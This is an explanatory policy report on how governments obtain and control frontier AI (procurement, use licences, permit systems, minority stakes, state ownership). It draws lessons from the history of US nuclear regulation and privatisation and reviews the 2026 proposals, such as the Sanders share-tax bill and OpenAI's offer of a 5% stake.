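# State ownership, licensing and public procurement of frontier AI

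## How a government can obtain and control advanced AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise intelligence reports or help a physicist with a calculation. Private companies build nearly all frontier models. Felt and Pan report in *Governance of AI* (2026) that the US General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many federal agencies, has made it easier for them to get access to frontier systems from firms including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

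A developer trains a model by having computers process enormous amounts of text and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, to improve the model's predictions. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model or train it further to change its behavior. Everyone else has to get access through whoever holds the files. Much of what follows depends on where those files are stored, who may alter them and who can switch the model off.

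Defence is the most obvious reason for a state to want access to advanced AI. Anthropic says US national security agencies use its model, Claude, for work that includes intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. States also have many civilian uses for AI. According to Felt and Pan, US federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses by April 2026, in areas such as internal operations and healthcare, and 445 of these counted as high-impact.

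Governments want to control advanced AI, not just obtain it, partly for safety and partly because they depend on a few firms. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned early in 2026 that malicious hackers could exploit its Mythos model's skill at finding software flaws, and that officials grew steadily more worried. In its lawsuit against the government, Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and a department with one supplier has little to fall back on when the two disagree. Officials are not used to this position. Aric Hagberg leads computational sciences at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bomb. He told Joshua Keating, for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear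 supercomputer*, that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

A government can have access to an AI model but almost no control over it, as any subscriber does. It can also exercise control without having access, by blocking the release of a model it never uses.

### Two meanings of "licensing"

The word "licensing" can refer to permission that the government receives or permission that it grants. A use licence is a contract that lets the government use technology the developer still owns. Under a permit system, a firm may not build, release or operate something until officials agree. Nuclear law, for example, calls its permits licences.

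The rights a government gets from a use licence depend on the licence's terms. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, the agreement for running a US Energy Department physics laboratory, includes a generous licence in its terms for research partners. It gives the government a "paid-up nonexclusive, irrevocable, worldwide license" to copy the covered material and make new works from it. Paid-up means no further fees are due, nonexclusive means the owner may also license others, and irrevocable means the owner cannot withdraw the licence. An ordinary software subscription is nonexclusive but usually not paid-up, irrevocable or worldwide.

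The United States has no formal permit system for frontier models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which the government can vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rejects a licensing or preclearance regime, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI first released it to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. This looked much like a permit system. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) cites a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had placed an export control order on Anthropic,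 which took two new models offline to comply with a ban on their use by foreign nationals. Gold found AI companies confused about which agency was in charge. OpenAI agreed to wait although no settled legal framework required it to, and said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default. A government with enough informal leverage may be able to restrict a model's release without a statute, at least for a few weeks.

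### The options, in rough order of state control

In an **ordinary purchase**, an agency buys what any customer can buy, on the developer's standard terms. In a **purchase with conditions**, the government uses its bargaining power as a buyer to change those terms. The contract may require tests or documents, or widen or narrow the permitted uses. "Procurement" covers both kinds of purchase and the rules for them.

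Under a **use licence with installed weights**, the developer gives the government a working copy of the model, which the government runs on its own machines. The developer still owns the model and keeps its own copy. A **permit system** applies to the developer's dealings with everyone, whether or not the state is a customer.

With a **minority stake**, the government holds some of a company's shares. The US government already has one in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies. Shares give the government a claim on profits, but they give it control only if they carry enough votes or special rights. **Full ownership** gives the state the whole company, including its model weights, computers and contracts, though the staff can still resign. The last option is a **state-built model**, which a public body trains for itself.

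The table sets out the usual position under each option. A contract or statute can move any of these entries.

| Option | Who holds the weights | Who sets the rules of use | Who can update or withdraw the model | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Developer or its cloud provider | Developer, within the law | Developer | Developer pays for development; government pays a fee |
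| Purchase with conditions | Developer or cloud provider | Both, through the contract | Developer, within limits in the contract | As above, plus the cost of meeting and checking the conditions |
| Use licence with installed weights | Government has a copy; developer keeps the original | Both on paper; government in daily practice | Developer supplies new versions; government decides whether to install them or stop using the model | Government pays for the licence, machines, power and operators |
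| Permit system | Developer | State sets the outer limits; developer sets the rest | Developer, but the state can refuse or suspend a release | Developer bears compliance and delay; state pays its examiners |
| Minority stake | Company | Company management | Company management | Taxpayers fund the stake and share gains and losses |
| Full ownership | State-owned company | State | State | Taxpayers pay for the takeover and fund later losses |
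| State-built model | State | State | State | Taxpayers, from the first chip onwards |

The order of the middle options is approximate. A strict permit system constrains a developer far more than a small block of shares does, and a state can combine several options. The Cairo Review expects the United States to do so in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then conditional permission for some releases, then classified work and priority access for the government. It expects a takeover to become a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis intervenes. "Soft nationalisation" is the common name for this growth of state control through contracts, rules and pressure, and The Cairo Review argues that it is already under way. The forecast rests on a few months of unusual events, though the June restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic fit it.

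### How a model reaches a government user

The simplest option is to use a model on **the developer's servers**. An official types a question, the text goes to a data centre that the developer owns or rents, and the answer comes back. The government needs no special hardware, but the developer can replace the model overnight or close the account, and depending on the contract it may be able to read the traffic. Government data also leaves the government's control, which rules this option out for secrets.

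With **a government cloud**, a model runs in a part of a cloud company's data centres reserved for one agency or for government work. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, set up a version of this by running its own instance of ChatGPT in its own section of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where staff can ask sensitive but unclassified questions (Sandia National Laboratories, *SandiaAI chat*). A corporate licence for the ordinary product would have been easier to arrange.

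Describing a model as cloud-hosted reveals little about who controls it, however. Two 2026 accounts of classified work for the Pentagon show how widely arrangements can differ. After Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over terms of use, the administration accused the company of being able to tamper with Claude in wartime. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, responded in a court filing that Anthropic had never been able to make Claude stop working, alter it or shut off access. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) adds that any update would need approval from both the government and the cloud provider. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), a later filing said that the company had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch". Anthropic had a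 strong incentive to stress its lack of control, but it made these claims in court, where a false statement would have serious consequences.

One developer says it has no control over its model inside a classified system, whereas OpenAI says it kept several controls in the agreement it reached with the Pentagon in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates the "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software that check how people use the model. OpenAI can update those filters to verify that the department stays within agreed limits, and security-cleared OpenAI staff take part. The company refused to put the model on "edge" devices, which are hardware in the field where a weapon could use the model without a connection. It also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

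The last route is to copy the model's **weights onto isolated government hardware**, which has no internet connection. The government then runs the model itself, and the developer cannot remotely monitor its use, cut off access or send improvements.

### The installation at Los Alamos

The clearest public example of isolated deployment is at Los Alamos, in New Mexico. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its o-series models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers from Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, the three laboratories responsible for US nuclear weapons research, would share Venado.

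The weights of OpenAI's o3 model arrived in May 2025. According to Vox, a group from OpenAI brought them in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. Anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have had the model itself, and changing passwords would not have revoked their access.

Venado already belonged to the laboratory's computing centre. It contains 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which combine a general processor with one suited to AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on Venado, which then ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers. Scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network so that they could use the model on weapons questions such as the ageing of plutonium. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992, so its weapons laboratories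 rely on simulation and on the records of more than 1,000 earlier tests. Staff type questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as anyone else would.

Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". The move to the classified network cut off some unclassified projects that had been running on Venado. The laboratory planned two more machines for the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. A large supercomputer can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and, according to Vox, lasts three to five years on average. Under this arrangement, the government pays those costs.

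OpenAI published only a few of the terms. There would be "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. These terms don't specify whether OpenAI can veto a use or only comment on it. Neither its announcement nor the laboratory's August account gives a price or a duration, or specifies whether the laboratories may alter the weights, whether OpenAI must supply newer models, or whether it can demand the files back. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a memorandum the company signed with the department in December 2025, which provides for sharing information and leaves the details of future projects to later agreements.

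It seems reasonable to class the deal as a use licence, because the government runs a copy of the model and OpenAI is not reported to have given up any ownership. Neither side uses the term in these announcements, and outsiders cannot tell how strong the licence is. On terms like Fermilab's, the laboratories could keep the model indefinitely and build on it, but under a one-year lease they would have to delete it when the lease ended. Because Venado is on a closed system, it seems clear that OpenAI would need the laboratory's cooperation to withdraw the model, and the laboratory would need OpenAI's to replace it. The laboratory's need grows as the model becomes outdated, and by June 2026, thirteen months after the briefcase delivery, OpenAI was already releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

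A general model also lacks the laboratories' secret data, so the same three laboratories have tried training their own. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes their prototype. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia, who led the project, said that commercial models often fall short on questions specific to nuclear security. The prototype uses federated learning, in which each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data. The laboratories then exchange the updated weights, average them into a single model, and send that model back to each site for another round, so the data never leaves the site where it is held. The prototype shows that the method works across three sites, but not that the state could match a frontier developer. It also relies on private companies' work, including training software from Nvidia and Meta.

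### Claims for and against

People who favour one option over another rely mostly on predictions about how states and firms will behave. The history of older technologies offers some evidence for checking these predictions.

The main argument for state ownership is that a state responsible for national security should decide when to release a powerful model and how to use it, without any company having a veto. The counterargument is that a takeover would be slow and expensive, would end up in court, and would drive away the researchers who made the company valuable.

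Supporters of a use licence say it puts a leading model on the government's own machines while private investors carry the risk of developing it. Sceptics reply that the model starts to become outdated as soon as it is delivered, and that the government must go back to the same developer for the next one, on whatever terms it can get at that point.

The argument for procurement conditions is that a large buyer can raise standards across a market without a new law, since firms that change a product to win a government contract will often sell the improved version to everyone. The argument against them is that they bind only the firms that want the contract, and that agencies short of skilled staff will struggle to write good conditions or notice when a supplier breaks them. Felt and Pan find that US agencies have this shortage.

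## Nuclear technology: state monopoly and its partial release to private firms

The United States began its nuclear industry as a state monopoly and spent the next half century handing parts of it to private firms. Over that history, it tried full state ownership, permits, private management of public property and the sale of a state company. People who want firmer control of AI often cite nuclear power as the model.

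Reactors and atomic bombs both release energy by splitting heavy atoms, and they need similar material. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Enrichment plants raise that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90% for weapons. A running reactor also turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used in bombs too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), the plants that make civilian fuel can also make material for warheads, and diplomats have tried to keep the two uses separate since the Second World War.

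### The monopoly of 1946

The US Army built the first atomic bombs in a secret wartime programme called the Manhattan Project. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the programme's property to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. It also made the commission the sole owner of every plant that could make enough fissionable material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) for a bomb.

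The commission also owned the fissionable material. If a researcher lawfully made some with private money, the commission took title to it but had to compensate the researcher. The commission could lend material for research, medicine or approved industrial uses, in amounts too small for a weapon, and had to recall it from anyone who ignored its safety standards. Congress left most uranium mining in private hands, though miners needed a permit to transfer the ore they had mined.

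A company could apply for a permit to use atomic energy for civilian purposes, but outside research, the commission could not approve any activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. A uranium reactor makes plutonium whenever it runs, so in practice this rule kept private companies out of nuclear power.

Congress controlled information more strictly than property. Ordinarily a document becomes secret when an official classifies it. Under the 1946 Act, all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power was "restricted data" from the start, no matter who produced it, until the commission decided that publication was safe. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who disclosed it in order to harm the United States faced up to 20 years in prison or, if the jury recommended it, life imprisonment or death.

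The courts have never fully settled whether this rule can bind a private writer who works from public sources. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, with compensation for existing owners. Civilian inventions could still be patented, but the commission could declare an important patent "affected with the public interest". Permit holders could then use the invention without the owner's consent, for a reasonable royalty. Congress provided for this compulsory licensing eight years before it let a private firm run a power reactor.

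### Permits for private reactors, 1954

Within a decade, Congress had decided that the national interest would be better served if private companies developed civilian nuclear power under federal supervision, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in a 1978 Supreme Court opinion. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, a company could build and own a reactor if the commission gave it a permit.

The United States kept title to the enriched uranium and plutonium used as fuel and charged the company for using them. Congress did not allow private ownership until 1964.

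A commercial permit ran for up to 40 years and could be renewed. Applicants had to show that their project had a useful purpose, agree to the commission's safety rules and hand over whatever technical information the commission needed for safety or defence. Companies that were foreign-owned or foreign-controlled could not qualify. Before granting a commercial permit, the commission had to consult the Attorney General, who had 90 days to advise whether the permit would harm competition. People who worked a reactor's controls needed their own permits.

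Congress kept a way to restore state control. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the commission could suspend licenses, enter facilities to recover nuclear material, or order a private reactor to operate. It would have to pay compensation for any resulting damage.

The 1954 Act also narrowed the patent ban so that it covered only weapons, and set out a procedure for compulsory licences. A company that wanted to use someone else's patent had to show that the invention was of primary importance to its work and that the owner would not license it on reasonable terms. The commission then had 60 days to hold a hearing. President Eisenhower had asked for a temporary power of this kind because only a few firms had learned the technology as government contractors, and he worried they would build a patent monopoly. The provision covered only patents whose owners had applied before September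 1959.

A similar rule would do less for competition in AI, because developers protect their models mainly by keeping the weights and training methods secret, and a patent licence would not give a rival access to either.

### The cap on damages and the split of 1974

Permits alone did not bring in much private money. A serious accident could bankrupt a utility, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible loss. Burger noted that utilities and equipment makers had testified to Congress in 1956 and 1957 that they would not take part without a limit on their liability.

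Congress limited private firms' liability for reactor accidents in *Public Law 85-256* (1957), usually called the Price-Anderson Act. The operator of a large reactor had to buy as much insurance as private companies would sell, which at first was $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and liability for a single accident was capped at the total of $560 million. For the government's cover, operators paid $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat their reactor could produce, so a plant with 500 megawatts of heat output paid $15,000 a year.

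People living near two planned plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap, and a trial judge agreed that it encouraged irresponsibility. The Supreme Court reversed him. Burger reasoned that the cap did not weaken the safety review and that the risk of bankruptcy gave a utility enough reason to be careful.

Congress has since moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current arrangement. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operator of every large reactor in the country pays up to $158 million per reactor, regardless of which one failed. With 95 reactors in the scheme, these payments could total about $15 billion. The insurance and a 5% surcharge bring the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any loss above that.

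Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, while supporters say that victims get their money faster and more reliably than they would through ordinary lawsuits. The worst US accident so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million, so nobody has had to draw on the industry-wide layer of coverage. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident at three US reactors would be $47.8 billion.

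AI developers have built frontier models without any such cap, so the main reason for the 1957 bargain seems not to apply to them. The shared levy may be more useful, because it gives each firm a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. But it would be a heavy burden with so few firms, since five developers would each have to pledge $3 billion to match the $15 billion that 95 reactors provide.

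Another problem was that Congress had given the commission two conflicting jobs, protecting the public and encouraging the industry. In the 1954 Act, Congress had also told it to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation on experimental reactors. By the early 1970s, many critics thought the commission was putting promotion ahead of safety. Congress abolished it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Research and weapons production went to a separate agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. A government that buys frontier models, promotes their makers and decides whether they may release them would face the same conflict.

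### State laboratories under private management

The government kept its weapons plants and laboratories after 1954, but mostly hired outside organisations to run them. This arrangement, known as "government-owned, contractor-operated", goes back to the Manhattan Project. The 1946 Act let the commission hire contractors to produce material in its plants if they reported on their work, accepted frequent inspections and did not subcontract without permission. The Energy Department inherited the system, and contractors run 16 of its 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos, where OpenAI installed o3, is run by a company that Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California formed for the purpose.

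The department owns the land, buildings and equipment. The staff work for the contractor and are not civil servants, so the laboratory can offer salaries outside the federal pay scales. When a contract changes hands, most staff stay and work for the new contractor. The department reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and pays a management fee, part of which usually depends on an annual performance review.

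Under the 1954 Act, the commission owned any nuclear invention that came out of its contracts unless it waived its claim. But since the 1980s, universities and other nonprofit contractors have been able to keep title to many inventions, while the government keeps a free licence to use them.

The government carries nearly all the financial risk of an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Energy Department can cover its contractors' entire liability for a nuclear accident, up to $16.6 billion. The department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, but a nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its management fee. Employees and directors who knowingly break the rules can face criminal penalties.

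The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the department's contract management on its list of high-risk programmes in 1990 and has since narrowed the entry but not removed it. Auditors have repeatedly complained that officials rely too much on contractors' assessments of their own work.

In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the building that holds its weapons-grade uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general found that the contractor had left security cameras broken for months. Federal officials at the site had known about some of the problems but believed they no longer had the authority to intervene.

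The opposite complaint is also common. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, told the department that it was giving its laboratories far too many detailed instructions. Both criticisms may be right, since an agency that demands a lot of paperwork can still overlook a fault such as a broken camera.

The contractor model could suit a government that wanted to own a frontier AI model but could not recruit the people to build one. The government would own the data centre and the weights, and pay a company to do the work. However, its officials would have to supervise people who understood the technology much better than they did. The Energy Department has had this difficulty even in nuclear weapons, where the government has 80 years of expertise.

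### The sale of the enrichment business

Congress went furthest towards privatisation with uranium enrichment. The government's plants pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, a process that used enormous amounts of electricity. They supplied nearly all the non-communist world's enriched uranium until the 1970s, when European competitors began to take their customers.

Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The state-owned company took over the enrichment business the following year and leased plants in Kentucky and Ohio. Supporters argued that a commercial company could set prices and invest more freely than a government department, and that a sale would raise money for the Treasury. In July 1998 the government sold the whole company to private investors for about $1.9 billion. Most of this came from the sale of shares,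 and the company borrowed much of the rest.

As the US government's agent, the company also had a public duty to buy the reactor fuel that Russia was making by diluting 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium over 20 years under a 1993 agreement. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed privatizing the company. He argued that although every Russian shipment made the world safer, a private firm with its own uranium to sell would have a reason to keep the Russian material off the market.

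The Russian deliveries continued until the agreement ended in 2013, despite disputes over price. The company fared worse, and stopped enriching uranium in Ohio in 2001 and in Kentucky in 2013. It planned to replace the old plants with centrifuges, which use far less electricity, but did not get the $2 billion federal loan guarantee it wanted. Demand also fell after the Fukushima accident. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged later that year as Centrus Energy.

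By then the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States belonged to Urenco, a European company. Congress passed legislation in late 2023 to support domestic nuclear fuel production, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government had kept responsibility for cleaning up the old plants, and the cleanup will cost many times what it received for the company.

This doesn't prove that privatisation caused the failure. The plants were already old in 1998, and a state-owned company would have faced the same competitors and the same fall in demand. It could have used public money to replace the plants sooner, or wasted that money on keeping them open. But the government still needed what the company produced after selling it. A state that relies on a private AI developer for military work could be in the same position if the developer ran out of money.

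### How well the comparison fits AI

Some proposals for a state-led AI programme are named after the Manhattan Project, while others copy the permit system that followed it. Both kinds start from the scale of the possible harm. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the damage could far exceed what its developer could pay, and a lawsuit afterwards could not compensate the people killed. Congress faced the same problem with reactors and required permission in advance. AI and nuclear technology also both have obvious military value, and foreign governments have a strong reason to steal them. o3 was taken to Los Alamos under armed escort, much as plutonium is moved.

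Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres and chips from a very concentrated supply chain. (The IAEA is the international nuclear inspectorate, and the NPT is the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.) By his count, each of the goods under international nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A government could make access to those chips depend on compliance with its rules, much as the Atomic Energy Commission could recall uranium from a careless user.

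The comparison is much weaker for finished models. An inspector can weigh uranium and check the result against the records, so a theft would show up as a shortfall. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, and the owner may never find out. The commission could also lend out uranium in quantities too small for a bomb, but no fraction of a model's weights would be both harmless and useful to a borrower.

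Control over chips only partly makes up for this, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. Belfield also accepts that his proposals would be much less effective if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

In 1946 Congress was mostly taking control of things the government had already paid for, from people who already worked for it. Private investors paid for most of frontier AI, and under the US Constitution the government would have to compensate them for a takeover. AI also already has a vast civilian market, while nuclear technology had none in 1946, and Congress stated in the Act that nobody could yet determine how civilian use would affect society. The United States has 94 reactors at 54 sites, few enough for inspectors to know each one, whereas federal agencies alone have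 reported thousands of uses of AI. A "born secret" rule for AI would cover work that thousands of researchers around the world have already published.

On balance, the evidence favours limited use of the nuclear analogy. Permits for a few developers and their data centres look feasible, but state ownership of every copy of a dangerous model, on the pattern of 1946, does not.

### What a permit for frontier models would have to define

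Pre-release review of frontier models is voluntary in the US, so Congress would have to design a permit system almost from scratch. The table compares what nuclear law settled with what Congress would still have to decide about AI.

| Question | Reactors | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a permit? | A plant that uses or makes significant amounts of nuclear material | Perhaps any model above a set amount of training computation |
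| At what stage? | Before construction and before operation | Before training, before internal use, before release, or at each stage |
| Who applies? | The plant's owner; control-room operators need their own permits | The developer, the data centre's owner, or anyone who modifies the model |
| What evidence counts? | Engineering analysis, expert review and public hearings | Tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and security |
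| How long does it last? | Up to 40 years, with renewals | Perhaps until the next major update |
| Who pays for a disaster? | Insurers, then all reactor owners, up to a cap | Not settled |

Belfield suggests starting with advance notice of large training runs and a risk assessment for each. Regulators might later have to approve a run before it began, audit data centres, set security standards and use independent tests to decide whether a developer could release the model. He would apply these rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a figure from a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

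The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger, but developers know the figure before training starts, whereas regulators often learn what a model can do only after training or release. A computation threshold would need frequent revision, since a more efficient method could achieve the same capability with an amount just below it.

A standard for acceptable risk from AI would be harder to write. The 1954 Act also set a vague test, requiring the commission to refuse a permit that would be "inimical" to national security or public health, but the commission's engineers could turn that into limits on pressure, temperature and radiation. Testers can show that an AI model will help with a dangerous task, but they cannot yet rule out that some user will find a way to make it help.

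Frequent updates would also make AI models harder to license than reactors. A reactor's design stays much the same for decades, but developers change their models every few months and customers can often train them further. Requiring a permit for every change would hold up the whole industry, while requiring none would mean a developer could submit one model for approval and sell a rather different one. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, which the industry regarded as fast, but an AI developer may replace a model in less time than that.

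### The case for and against AI permits

Supporters argue that requiring a permit puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model and stands to profit from it. Without that requirement, officials have to discover a danger and prove it, possibly after release. The requirement would also apply to very few firms. Belfield expects that only a handful of companies could afford frontier training, that each would train a model once or twice a year, and that compliance would be a small part of the cost.

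Critics reply that a permit system tends to protect the firms that already have permits. A large developer can pay for a compliance department and withstand a year's delay, but a new competitor may not be able to. Congress saw this danger in 1954, so it brought in the Attorney General and compulsory patent licences. Critics also expect a cautious regulator to block useful products, because officials are blamed for accidents but get no credit when a medicine arrives sooner.

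The evidence is mixed on whether regulation caused the decline of nuclear construction, which is the favourite example of its critics. The Congressional Research Service attributes two decades of stagnation largely to cheap natural gas, renewable energy and slow growth in demand for electricity. By late 2008 companies had announced up to 30 new reactors, but most of those projects stalled as gas prices fell and the prospects for carbon limits became unclear. Of the 13 reactors that closed between 2013 and April 2022, seven could not compete in their electricity markets, three needed expensive repairs and three closed under agreements with state regulators. Still, Congress considered the risk of regulatory delay serious enough in 2005 to offer insurance against it, and safety rules may partly explain why reactors became too expensive to compete.

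Critics have a stronger argument about political power. An official who can refuse a permit can punish a company for its politics or for turning down a government contract. Supporters can answer that the government already restricted two developers' models in June 2026 without an AI permit law, and that officials would be more restrained under a statute with public hearings, deadlines and a right of appeal than they are when they apply pressure through private phone calls. This answer is weaker if officials would keep using informal pressure after gaining the formal power. The 1954 Act gives little reason to expect them to stop, since Congress gave the commission emergency powers over private reactors on top of its ordinary ones.

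## Proposals for public ownership of AI companies

The best-known 2024 proposals for state control of frontier AI used the Manhattan Project as their model. By 2026, the debate in Washington was mostly about how large a stake the public should hold in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether that stake should include voting rights.

### From a national project to public shares

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start its own project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He doubted that a private company could protect such a system from Chinese spies, and didn't think a company should decide how to use it. He expected the leading researchers to eventually work in secure government facilities, but didn't think the state would necessarily buy their employers. He thought the government's relationship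 with AI companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task). Despite the name, this was closer to a very large procurement scheme, in which Congress would give the executive branch long-term contracting powers and the money would go to private AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Two years later, competing private companies still build the leading American models.

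Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that a full takeover was unlikely because the government could get most of the control it wanted through more gradual measures. Their forecast has held up best so far of the three from 2024, given the June 2026 restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that private companies build the most advanced AI under their home government's rules, with people and governments worldwide able to buy shares in them. A foreign government that owned part of the leading company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Company law already covers how shareholders vote and get paid, so nobody would need to design a new international body. Bostrom recommended the model mainly because countries could adopt it quickly, and did not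 claim it was ideal.

Part of this model now exists, although no government adopted it. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company. Its chief executive and six co-founders together own only about 10% of the company. But the safety of a foreign investor's shares depends on the US government, and one senator has proposed that the government take half of every large AI company.

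### The Sanders bill

In June 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. Under the bill, any company with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue would pay a one-time tax in its own shares, leaving the Treasury with 50% of the company. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, would hold the shares.

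The company would have to issue the Treasury as many new shares as it already had. If it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100, and each old share would represent 0.5% of the company instead of 1%. Anthropic's seven founders would keep all their shares, but their stake would fall from about 10% to about 5%. Whenever the company later issued shares to employees or investors, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury.

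The tax would cover model developers, AI data centres, the chips inside them and advanced robotics. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were together worth only about $0.9 trillion at the time, so most of the $7 trillion would have to come from chipmakers and cloud companies. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off its AI operations into a separate firm with no shared directors.

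A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes. The president would choose its members from lists from House and Senate leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the company's solvency, even when this cost the other shareholders money.

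With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. But it would probably win most votes, because thousands of investors would hold the other half and many would not vote. The Treasury would also receive half of every class of share, so founders could not outvote it with shares that carry extra votes.

Sanders promises each American more than $1,000 a year. His bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value annually, and 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. The fund could not sell its shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders said the money would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI firms do not make a profit. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026)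 reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025. AI developers could not pay their part of such a dividend any time soon, so the payments would depend heavily on profitable chip and cloud companies.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won control of the next Congress in the November midterm elections, and Sanders plans several AI bills, including a ban on superintelligent AI, according to *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională* reports that he will also reintroduce an earlier bill to pause advanced AI development. He may well reintroduce the share tax too, but it was not among the plans reported in November. President Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote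 in both chambers.

### OpenAI's 5% and Trump's "I might"

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026 to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. In July, Sam Altman was reported to have discussed offering the US government 5% of the company, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. He suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund.

Giving the government 5% of OpenAI's shares would cost existing shareholders little and, on ordinary terms, give the government almost no control. It could still benefit OpenAI, because the stake would give officials a reason to want the company to do well. Sanders told reporters that he wanted to go further than Altman and give the public the power to stop harmful developments.

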